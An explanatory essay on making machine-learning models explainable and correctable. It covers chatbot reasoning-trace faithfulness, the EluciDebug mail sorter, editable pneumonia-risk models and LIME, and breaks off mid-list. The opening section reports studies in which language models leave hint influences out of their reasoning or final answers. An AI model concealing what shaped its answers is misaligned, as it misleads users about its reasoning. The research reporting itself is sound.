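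These figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that models have become much more honest about their reasoning since 2025. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways. One method searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". Another added a panel of three language models to judge the cases where the search found nothing. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

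| Model | Phrase search | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by another. The methods disagreed most on hints about what someone else believed the answer to be. The phrase search and panel counted 97.3% of those traces as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. A trace can mention a professor's opinion that the answer is B and then present B as the result of an independent calculation. The phrase search would count this trace as faithful, but a stricter judge might not.

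The right standard depends on what the reader needs. A mention in the trace is enough to warn a student that the professor's opinion might have swayed the model. He can get better evidence of whether it did by asking again without the opinion, just as Glenn Rodríguez learned more about question 19 from the other prisoner's reassessment than he might have from a written explanation.

Comparisons that use the same judge are more reliable. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, DeepSeek's newer model had a higher rate than DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B had a higher rate than QwQ-32B, an older model from the same family that scored 56.3%. This is weak evidence of improvement within two families. Young ran the tests in February and March 2026, and the results may not hold for closed models or newer ones.

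Even a high rate of acknowledging hints in a test doesn't show that a model will acknowledge other influences on its answers. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites evidence that training models only to give correct answers can make their reasoning less faithful.

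### What chatbots show their users

The hint experiments are also relevant to how much of a trace a product should show. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The difference may also arise because a final answer is shorter and leaves out much of the trace. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not see an acknowledgement.

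Chen and colleagues compared what seven companies showed as of March 2026 to users of their apps and to developers who connect their own programs to the companies' models.

| Company | App users | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary | Summary |
| Google | Summary | Summary |
| Anthropic | Summary | Raw trace |
| xAI | Summary | Nothing |
| DeepSeek | Raw trace | Raw trace |
| Qwen | Raw trace | Raw trace |
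| Mistral | Raw trace | Raw trace |

The "Anthropic" row refers to Claude Opus 4, and the policy may differ for other models. The company decides what these summaries include, and they don't reproduce the model's exact words. Chen and colleagues say the summaries are meant to give users some transparency without overloading them or leaking sensitive material.

Overload is a good reason to summarise, because people struggled with raw traces. But ReTrace gave users the original text as well as a summary, while ChatGPT users get only the summary. If the summary leaves out a faulty calculation or a mention of the professor, the user can't recover it. She also can't tell whether a gap in the argument comes from the model's reasoning or from the summary. Offering the raw trace on request would solve this for readers who want to check, though it would also expose whatever the company is trying to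 protect.

Users who find the faulty step still can't correct it in ReasonDiag. One participant complained that the tool "only marks it but does not resolve it", and others wanted to edit wrong steps directly. In an ordinary chat, users can point out the mistake and ask for a new answer, which may fix the answer they get but doesn't change the model.

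## A mail sorter that its users can correct

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a mail program whose users can correct its model. The program shows which words and folder sizes led it to file a message where it did, and users can change whatever they think is wrong. The researchers call their approach explanatory debugging.

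In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice gets messages from her colleague Bob about both hockey and work. She wants the hockey messages in a sports folder and the work messages in a project folder. With an ordinary mail sorter that learns from examples, she can only move messages one at a time and hope it learns to sort by topic rather than sender. The hockey season may be over before Bob has written enough messages for that to work. If she can edit the words the sorter associates with the sports folder, she can just add "hockey".

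### How the sorter picks a folder

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which works out how probable each folder is from the words in a message and the sizes of the folders. For a choice between hockey and baseball, the calculation is

odds of hockey = (hockey messages / baseball messages) × product over words of (probability of the word in hockey / probability of the word in baseball)

The method is "naive" because it treats every word as separate evidence, even when two words usually appear together.

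Suppose the folders are the same size and a message contains the words "arena" and "Tuesday". "Arena" favours hockey 4 to 1, and "Tuesday" favours baseball 6 to 1. The odds of hockey are 1 × 4 × 1/6, or 4 to 6, so hockey gets 4/(4 + 6) = 40% and the message goes to baseball. The user sees that the day of the week has nothing to do with either sport and makes "Tuesday" neutral. The odds become 4 to 1, and hockey rises to 80%.

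Folder size affects the odds in the same way. If the baseball folder held four times as many messages as the hockey folder, the corrected odds for hockey would fall from 4:1 to 1:1, a probability of 50%.

A ratio as strong as 6 to 1 can come from very few messages. The program estimates each word's probability as

(word's count in the folder + added count) / (the same sum for all words)

The added count is normally 1, so that a word that has never appeared in a folder doesn't get a probability of zero. If "Tuesday" has appeared five times in baseball and never in hockey, and the totals are equal, the ratio is (5 + 1)/(0 + 1), or 6 to 1.

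Users' corrections work through the added count. EluciDebug shows a pair of bars for each word, one per folder. When the user drags the hockey bar for "Tuesday" up to match the baseball bar, the program raises hockey's added count from 1 to 6, as if it had seen the word there five more times. (This also changes the totals a little, which the example ignores.)

### Sound, complete and short enough to read

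Kulesza and colleagues based EluciDebug on seven principles, three about explanations and four about corrections.

| Principle | What it means | How EluciDebug applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | What the explanation says about the model is true | Word sizes in the display come from the model's own probabilities |
| Complete | The explanation covers the whole model | The screen shows all the words in use, the folder sizes and the confidence |
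| Not overwhelming | People can take it in | The model starts with only ten words |
| Actionable | People can correct the explanation directly | Users add words, remove them or drag their bars |
| Reversible | People can take a correction back | An undo button works without limit |
| Always honoured | The program does not disregard a correction | Added counts grow as real counts grow, so new mail does not drown out an edit |
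| Visible in its effects | People see what each correction did | Arrows mark changes in confidence, and a grey background marks messages that have switched folder |

Completeness conflicts with not overwhelming people. A model may use 10,000 words to sort mail, and a list of the ten most important would leave out nearly all of them. Soundness can also conflict with readability, because a short explanation of a complicated model may describe a simpler model than the one actually in use.

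Stumpf's *Making Human-Centred Machine Intelligence Intelligible* describes an earlier experiment that varied the soundness and completeness of a music recommender's explanations. The recommender built 100 decision trees, each a set of tests on features such as loudness and tempo, and counted how many predicted that the listener would like a song. The soundest explanation showed four of these trees. A less sound one showed a single tree that approximated all 100, and the least sound showed one test on one feature. The most complete explanations also included the recommender's confidence and a flow chart of the whole process.

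People with the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the top four scores for understanding the recommender, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. Only people with the fullest explanations correctly described how the program selected songs. The researchers had expected full explanations to overload people and medium ones to work best.

The study was small, as two transcripts made up 12% of its data, which implies about 17 people in four groups. It also scored people on how well they could explain the recommender, whereas the people who struggled with eight weights on the screen were trying to price apartments. More detail may help people who want to know how a program works but hinder those using it for another task. Participants in the music study said they would attend to explanations only if this helped them control the recommendations, which is one reason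 Kulesza and colleagues made their own explanations editable.

EluciDebug avoids the conflict by using a small model. It starts with the ten words that best separate the two folders, so it can list every word it uses. In the researchers' tests, the sorter did no better with 50 words than with ten. But the limit hurt its performance once people had labelled a lot of messages.

### What 77 users achieved in half an hour

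Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations or a word list, in which they could only tell the program which folder a message belonged in. The messages came from online discussion groups about hockey and baseball. The program started with five labelled messages in each folder and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and everyone had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible.

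The EluciDebug users added 34.5 words on average, adjusted words 18.3 times and removed 8.2 words, including 7.4 of the ten the program had chosen. They labelled 47 messages, while the other group labelled 182.

The researchers measured the sorters with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of messages filed under a topic that belong there, with recall, the share of the topic's messages that the program finds:

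F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Average result | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the sorter, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Corrections per person, including labels | 108 | 182 |
| Gain in F1 per correction, in hundredths | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Final F1 with the words in use | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1 after retraining on the labels with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |

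According to the paper's abstract, EluciDebug increased understanding by 52%, based on scores of 15.8 for the group that used it and 10.4 for the other group. Participants saw three short training messages about swimming and tennis, then said where the program would file 12 new messages and why. A researcher graded only the reasons. But during this test the EluciDebug group had a sheet showing the weights of the words, and the other group did not. About three-quarters of the gap came from words with no obvious link to either sport, which the sheet would reveal. The test therefore shows that people could read the explanation and apply it, but not how much they had learned from half an hour with the program.

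The sheet did not help people answer questions about folder size. Most people in both groups got none of them right, although EluciDebug had shown the folder sizes beside every explanation. So people did not fully understand the system despite getting a complete explanation.

The abstract also says that people could correct mistakes "up to twice as efficiently", which refers to the gain per correction, not per minute. EluciDebug users made fewer corrections in the same half-hour, presumably because choosing a word takes longer than choosing a folder. Multiplying the average gain per correction by the average number of corrections gives a total improvement of roughly 0.37 for EluciDebug and 0.29 for labels only. EluciDebug users therefore improved their sorters by about a quarter more in the same time, which is still a useful gain.

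Even this comparison favours EluciDebug, because the labels-only sorter was also limited to ten words. The designers set that limit to keep the word list readable, but the labels-only group never saw a list. When the researchers retrained the sorters on each participant's labels using all the words, the labels-only group scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. The retraining left out the EluciDebug users' word edits, so the experiment doesn't show how well those edits would work with a full vocabulary.

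EluciDebug therefore seems best for someone like Alice, who has a new folder and few examples. With the same number of corrections, its users' sorters were always at least as good as the others. But someone with a few hundred labelled messages would probably be better off with a model that uses every word, even if she can't read the model. Kulesza and colleagues likewise suggest combining both types of correction where labelling is quick.

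The experiment measured how good the sorters became, not how many errors people noticed. Noticing errors was probably easy, since anyone who reads a message can usually tell whether it is about hockey or baseball, but knowing which word to change was harder.

### Corrections that make the sorter worse

Suppose a hockey message containing "player" lands in the baseball folder. The user makes "player" favour hockey 6 to 1, and the message moves to the hockey folder. But baseball messages mention players too. For one that contains "player" and a word favouring baseball 4 to 1, the estimated probability of baseball falls from 80% to 4/(4 + 6) = 40%, so the message wrongly moves to the hockey folder.

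In earlier work, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues had found that some users' corrections made predictions worse. To learn what made correcting difficult, they watched 11 pairs of students correct a sorter for emails from the energy company Enron, which had five folders and about 6,000 words (*Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, 2011). In 40 minutes, the average pair ran into 29 difficulties and filed about 16 messages. Forty percent of the difficulties were about which word or message to change. One pair considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" but rejected each because it could fit another folder. Another 28% of the difficulties were about how a change had affected, or would affect, other predictions.

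A designer could limit the damage from bad corrections by giving users' corrections less weight, but this would weaken good corrections too. In an earlier system, the researchers blended the user's setting with the program's own estimate, which frustrated people because the program seemed to "disobey" them. EluciDebug follows the user's setting and relies on the undo button to limit the harm.

Undo helps only people who notice that a correction went wrong. EluciDebug shows how many messages in each folder it has sorted correctly, but it can count only messages already labelled with the right folder. Three users labelled no messages, so they had only the ten starting messages to judge by. They could also watch the confidence scores, but making "player" a hockey word would raise the scores of some wrong predictions. A safer design might have users label a few random messages before they edit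 words, and then test each edit on those messages.

### Why word weights do not carry over to neural networks

In the mail sorter, "Tuesday" has one ratio that applies to every message. A large neural network has no such number for the user to change. It combines each word with the words around it through many layers of calculation, so "Tuesday" may matter in one message and not in another. Changing one of the network's internal weights could affect many words, and nobody could predict the effect by looking at the weight.

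A designer could instead display a simpler model that imitates the network, with one weight per word. But the imitation might be inaccurate, and correcting it would not change the network unless something transferred the correction.

Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, survey other methods. Many begin with an explanation of a single prediction, such as a set of highlighted words, and let the user say which of them should not count. Some then turn the correction into training examples. If the user rejects "Tuesday", for instance, the program could add copies of the message that name other days and keep the same folder. Others retrain the model with an extra penalty:

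total penalty = penalty for wrong labels + λ × reliance on inputs the user rejected

λ sets how much weight the correction gets in training. If it is too small, the model may barely change, and if it is too large, some correct predictions may become wrong. The user can't know what the correction did until someone tests the retrained model. Teso and colleagues conclude that no general method yet meets all the principles behind explanatory debugging. Where the stakes justify it, designers can choose a model that people can edit directly, as researchers have done for pneumonia risk.

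### When the model belongs to everyone

Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, applied the ideas behind EluciDebug to loan decisions. They designed a program with the help of 12 people in the United States, Britain and Japan, then tested it online with 388 people. Users without technical training could see why the model had made a decision and change the weight of any feature they thought was making it unfair. A similar display could have shown Eric Loomis whether his sex had raised his COMPAS risk score.

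But correcting a loan model differs from correcting a mail sorter, because no single applicant can decide what counts as a fair loan the way Alice decides what belongs in her sports folder. Nakao and colleagues cite a study in which non-experts' ideas of fairness came closest to demographic parity, meaning that each group gets favourable decisions at the same rate. They also cite a study in which people tended to rate algorithms that favoured them as fairer, even when the algorithms were biased against particular groups.

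If two users want opposite weights, a shared model cannot apply both corrections. If everyone could edit it directly, the last person to do so would control everybody's loan decisions. It makes more sense to collect these edits as evidence for the people responsible for the model, who can check how each change would affect other applicants.

### Correcting a chatbot in words

Chatbot users rarely correct errors, even though they can do so in plain language, which ought to be easier than adjusting weights. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which roughly 4% contained feedback, some of it as vague as "wrong".

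They interviewed 16 people to find out why and identified four barriers. The chatbot loses track of the goal, so people start a new chat instead of correcting it. People can't easily check whether it has followed a correction. They struggle to explain what is wrong, and they often give too little information for the chatbot to act on. Some inexperienced users didn't know that they could give feedback.

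The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chat program running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users could attach comments to passages, undo a turn, compare two versions side by side, and open a panel of clarifying questions generated by the model. Twenty people completed one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each.

| Average result | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
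|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% |
| Feedback that said what to change | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Feedback that was clear | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Characters per piece of feedback | 242 | 585 |
| Users' rating of the result, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

The differences in clarity and in the rating of the result were not statistically significant. People gave more detailed feedback but didn't think it produced better writing, and nine of the 20 said the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. Independent readers might have seen an improvement that the writers missed, but the study didn't include any.

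FeedbackGPT also has a button that asks the model to explain how it interpreted the user's feedback. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an explanation written after the answer will be more faithful to it, but, like a reasoning trace, it can leave out something that influenced the answer. Users can better judge whether the correction worked by comparing the old and new versions.

### Whether an edit changes later behaviour

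An edit in EluciDebug affects the next prediction because the edited number is part of the calculation. A correction in a chat adds text to the model's input, and the model may follow it, stop following it later or apply it too broadly. Designers can make some corrections more dependable by enforcing them outside the model.

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) does this in SpotMe, an assistant that offers help without being asked. SpotMe tracks the user's screen, speech and mouse while she explores a page of data, and every 15 seconds a language model decides whether to stay silent, ask if she wants help, or help directly. Users can switch off any of these sources, rule out types of help, and limit how far SpotMe may go.

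If the user turns off the microphone, the program leaves her speech out of what it sends to the model. If she allows SpotMe only to ask, the program checks the model's decision and blocks direct help. Neither setting depends on the model following an instruction. The limits on types of help are less secure, because the model labels the type of help it offers. An interpretation of the data could get past a ban on interpretations if the model labelled it as something else.

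SpotMe also has an audit panel, which shows what it detected, what it inferred the user was doing, and why it spoke or stayed silent. Sixteen people tried it in sessions of about 90 minutes. All said that seeing the decisions to stay silent helped them understand SpotMe, and several had previously mistaken its silence for a delay. But five couldn't tell how SpotMe had reached a conclusion about them from the evidence, such as "confused" from mouse movements. The panel may not be able to show this, because its explanations are written for users and don't record the model's internal reasoning.

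Disagreeing with an entry in the audit panel did not change what SpotMe did next. One participant wanted to tell it "Don't stay silent next time" about a particular decision, but the panel had no control for that. Another noticed that an earlier negative comment seemed to have influenced a later decision, which he didn't want. Khan and colleagues recommend letting users judge one decision without changing future ones, and choose explicitly when a judgement should carry over.

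The memories of chat assistants raise the same problem. ChatGPT and some other assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, which she can view and delete if they are wrong. This is close to Judy Kay's idea of a user model that its owner can open and correct. But the notes typically reach the model as text alongside a new question, so deleting one changes only what the model reads. If the assistant can also search old conversations, it may find the deleted fact there. And if a note isn't linked to the conversation it came from, the user can't trace the mistake the way Jane could with the orders for her niece.

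Neither Sharma's experiment nor Khan's tested whether deleting a stored memory changes later answers, but a user can check this herself. Suppose an assistant has wrongly noted that she is vegetarian. Before deleting the note, she asks for a dinner suggestion in ten new conversations, and none of the suggestions contain meat. She then deletes the note and asks again in ten more new conversations. If six of the new suggestions contain meat, the deletion very probably worked. If none do, the assistant may still be getting the idea from somewhere else, even if its memory page is empty.

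## A pneumonia risk model that experts could edit

A user of the mail sorter who removed an irrelevant word such as "Tuesday" could expect better sorting. Doctors who examined a model of pneumonia risk in the 1990s also found a pattern that had to be removed, but it was a real pattern in the hospital records, so removing it would make the model look less accurate.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people

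The doctors were part of a project in Pittsburgh to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable. The project had the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988.

In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) used a program to learn if-then rules from these records. One rule predicted high risk for anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 60. The doctors wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled low-risk to die. One set of rules met this target by labelling 35% of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, of whom 15 died. It classified only 45% of all the patients correctly, because it labelled so many survivors high-risk. Another set classified 90% correctly, but it labelled almost everyone low-risk, including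 422 of the 451 who died.

One night the rule learner came up with a surprising rule, that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The story comes from Rich Caruana, who worked on a neural network trained on the same data and describes the episode in a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). The doctors considered asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals probably admitted most of them at once, some of them to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. (Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, give the intensive care explanation as a fact, but in Caruana's talk it is the doctors' inference.)

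The rule correctly described how likely these patients were to die after hospitals had treated them quickly and aggressively. But a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how likely the patient is to die if sent home. A model that rated the patient low-risk might lead the doctor to withhold the treatment that had lowered the risk for similar patients.

The researchers knew that the records had this weakness. All 14,199 patients had been in hospital, so in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) had to assume that a patient very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. That assumption clearly fails for patients with asthma. Caruana points out that an insurer could still use the rule unchanged, because an insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care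 they actually get.

The neural network was the most accurate model, but the team decided not to use it on patients. They could have dealt with the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the network without the asthma patients. But the network had about 600 weights, and nobody could tell from them what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home. The team preferred logistic regression, which gives each feature one weight. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

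This caution sacrificed little accuracy on these records. Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The choice might have been harder on another pneumonia dataset, where Caruana and colleagues report a much larger advantage for the network.

### A risk score made of graphs

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same records in 2015 with a type of model that statisticians had invented in the 1980s, the generalised additive model, or GAM. Their version predicts

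log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) over features + sum of fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) over chosen pairs

Here p is the patient's probability of dying, and the left side is its log-odds. β₀ is a baseline, the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a graph of how many points to add or subtract for each value of one feature, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, and people can view it as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

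The model had 46 features and used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56 graphs. The age graph is low and flat until 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. In the heat map for age and cancer, risk is highest for the youngest cancer patients, perhaps because they had uncured childhood cancers.

Of the 14,199 patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. AUC here is the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a survivor. It was 0.857 for the model, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The differences are small, but they show that a readable model doesn't have to be less accurate on data like this.

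The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The project's researchers had not noticed the last two patterns in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care.

The graphs also exposed a quirk in the heart rate data. The recorded value was zero for 91% of patients and never between 40 and 120, because the database had used zero for both normal and missing measurements. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had no such graph to help them notice the false zeros in their data.

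### Editing the asthma graph

An expert edits the model by changing the points on a graph. Suppose a patient's log-odds are −2.1 before asthma is counted. This means a risk of 1 / (1 + e^2.1), or about 11%, which is close to the average for these patients. Suppose also that the asthma graph subtracts 0.3 (an invented figure) from the log-odds.

| Edit | Asthma term | Log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
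|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | −2.4 | 8% |
| Set the graph to zero | 0 | −2.1 | 11% |
| Redraw it so that asthma raises risk | +0.3 | −1.8 | 14% |

If a hospital sent home everyone with a risk below 10%, either edit would keep this patient in the hospital. Caruana and colleagues suggest both edits but can't say which number is right, because none of the patients in the records stayed at home. Setting the graph to zero stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but it doesn't show how dangerous asthma is without hospital care.

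In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises against deleting asthma from the records before training. He wants the model to learn the bad pattern as fully as it can, so that people can see it and remove it.

The reason is that other features can stand in for the missing one. Wheezing is also in the records. Suppose it really adds 0.2 to the log-odds, half of the patients who wheeze have asthma, and hardly anyone else does. A model trained without asthma would mix the two effects, and its wheezing graph would show roughly 0.2 − 0.15 = +0.05. A doctor would see a slight increase in risk and have no reason to object. But the model would give a wheezing patient with asthma a risk of 11.4%, compared with 13.0% if the researchers had trained it with asthma and then set the asthma graph to zero. Patients who wheeze for other reasons would get the same unwarranted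 reduction.

Even when asthma is kept in the model, its effect may be spread across several graphs. Cooper and colleagues list a feature that counts how many of ten diseases, including asthma, a patient has. In the 2015 model, having one of these diseases carries a slightly higher risk than having none. Part of the reduction in the asthma graph may therefore only offset this increase, and setting the asthma graph to zero would leave the increase in place, which errs on the safe side. But the graph for chronic lung disease lowers risk, and some of that reduction may come from patients who also have asthma. An expert who edited only the asthma graph would miss it.

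Caruana and colleagues warn that although the graphs exactly describe how the model calculates its predictions, adding or removing a feature and retraining could change the graphs for the other features. An expert who reads a graph as the effect of a disease on the body may edit the wrong graph.

### A tool for doctors and data scientists

Until recently, editing a model like this meant writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a browser program that lets people select part of a graph and drag it, flatten it, smooth it or set it to zero. They can also make a section rise or fall steadily while changing it as little as possible. The program shows how each edit changes accuracy, overall and for the patients it affects, and lists the features those patients have in common. It also saves every edit with a note of the reason, so others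 can review or undo it.

The researchers used it to edit the pneumonia model with a physician. They set the asthma graph to zero and flattened a sharp drop in risk after age 100 on the age graph. The age edit affected 28 people in a sample of 5,000, a disproportionate number of them women, and turned two correct predictions of survival into wrong predictions of death.

A second model used records of 26,564 patients at a large hospital to predict which children would be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors had waited to see whether medicine would lower the fever, delaying treatment beyond the period the model covered. The physician flattened the dip because it could make children look healthier than they were, and said of such edits that "taking out unpredictable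 behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer".

Seven data scientists also tried GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment. They rated it 7 out of 7 for enjoyment and 6.14 for ease of use, but the study didn't measure whether their edits improved the model. All seven had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own work, and many had to fix them. Two had to because American lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and these patterns would make the explanations strange.

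The participants disagreed about what counted as a fault. In the loan model, people with almost no debt had a lower predicted chance of repaying than people with a little. Five of the seven participants thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one of them to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another would not change it without asking a finance expert. One participant worried that anybody could now add whatever relationship they wanted.

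### What an expert has to know already

The asthma rule was unusually easy to catch; Caruana says that nobody needs a background in medicine to question it. The story is therefore limited evidence that readable models let experts find and remove mistakes.

In the age graph, risk jumps at 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not say whether this was an accident of the model or a sign that doctors treat patients over 85 differently. GAM Changer's designers and their physician still didn't know the cause, but they replaced the jump with a gradual rise from 81 to 87 because they worried that people just below the jump would miss out on care.

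The drop after 100 might also be real, since people who live that long may be unusually resilient. The physicians preferred to overestimate the risk of a few very old patients rather than deny care to someone who needed it. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement about which error does more harm, and someone with other priorities would edit the graph differently. Wang and colleagues note that in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms are the greater danger, they might mainly lower the predicted risks.

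Experts also notice only what surprises them. If some group of patients had died more often because hospitals treated them badly, the graph would show a high risk for that group, and a doctor who expected those patients to be frail would probably accept it.

Having many graphs can also make faults harder to find. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had 3,956 features and 4,456 graphs. They recommend sorting the graphs by importance, which is sensible, but a fault that affects only a few patients could be far down the list. The approach also needs features that people understand, such as age or asthma, so it is of little use for an image classifier that relies on the wrong cue.

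### Data scientists who trusted the graphs

Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists would notice faults that showed up in displays like these. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a model that predicted income from 1994 census records. Six had a GAM with its graphs, and five had a more opaque model with SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the features.

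The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, and the participants identified 2.5 of them on average. Most recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, and that 20 wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve it. They were much less likely to identify the other four problems, which were in the features.

| Problem in the features | Who noticed, out of 11 |
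|---|---|
| Age replaced with 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
| Education included twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

That makes 11 out of 44 chances, or 25%, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The false ages produced a spike at 38. One participant with the GAM graphs remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that the spike made sense. The duplicated education feature is another case of shared effects, since each copy looks less important than education really is. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

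A survey of 197 data scientists compared the two displays more carefully. People read the GAM graphs more accurately than the SHAP displays and found them less mentally demanding. The researchers rearranged the feature names for about half the participants, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, especially those using the GAM. But few people in any group voiced suspicions, and the rearrangement did not significantly change how ready people thought the model was for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated it as more ready than not.

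Doctors examining a model of a disease they treat might do better. Most of the 11 participants were unfamiliar with the census data, and nobody's health depended on their answers. But the participants build such models for a living, and they used the graphs to explain away oddities as well as to find them. A hospital would be unwise to assume that someone will catch a fault just because it is visible.

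### How anyone could know that an edit was right

A developer normally checks a change by testing the model on patients it has not seen. For the asthma edit, this test wrongly favors the original model. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and those hospitals gave people with asthma the same fast treatment. Suppose the test set had 1,000 people with asthma, of whom 80 died. The original model predicts a risk of 8%, which matches the deaths exactly, while the edited model predicts 11%, or 110 deaths. Caruana says in his slides that a model gets high accuracy on this test for predicting the wrong thing.

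A careless edit would usually lower the score as well, so a lower score doesn't show whether an edit was good or bad. Wang and colleagues treat accuracy on existing data as secondary and use it mainly to warn people who have accidentally ruined the model or harmed a particular group.

Records of patients whom doctors sent home would help, and Cooper and colleagues planned to use some. But doctors choose whom to send home, so those with asthma among them would tend to be the mildest cases. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would remove this bias, but Cooper and colleagues rule it out as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. They propose instead to randomly assign doctors to work with or without the model. If the doctors with the model sent more patients home and their patients did at least as well, that would be good evidence for using it.

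Such a trial could test the whole model more easily than a single edit. Researchers would need about 1,500 asthma patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between death rates of 8% and 11%, and more if they randomised doctors instead of patients. For most edits, a hospital will have to rely largely on medical knowledge from outside the data.

Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and track its performance over time. Even this monitoring can mislead, because the model predicts which children will receive treatment for sepsis. If a doctor treats a child because the model flagged her, the flag will count as correct whether or not she had sepsis.

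## Image classifiers that rely on the wrong cue

The doctors who questioned the asthma pattern could see the word "asthma" on a graph. An image classifier's inputs are the colours of thousands of pixels, which have no such labels, so researchers often explain its answers by highlighting parts of the picture. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used highlights to show students why a classifier had mistaken a husky for a wolf.

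The researchers made this classifier bad on purpose by training it on 20 photos chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Snow was a spurious cue, a feature that appears with the right answer in the training data but is not a valid reason for it.

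Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning saw the classifier's answers for ten photos. It got eight right, but it called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with highlights and answered again.

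| | Before highlights | After highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The highlights do seem to have helped, but the conditions were favourable. Twelve students had already suspected the background before seeing them, probably because of the two mistakes, though they suggested other patterns too. No group answered twice without highlights, so part of the improvement may have come from a second look at the photos.

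### How LIME finds the regions

The highlights came from a program called LIME, which can explain any classifier because it only needs to see how the answers change when the picture does. It works in six steps:

1. LIME divides the photo into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many copies of the photo, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
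4. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
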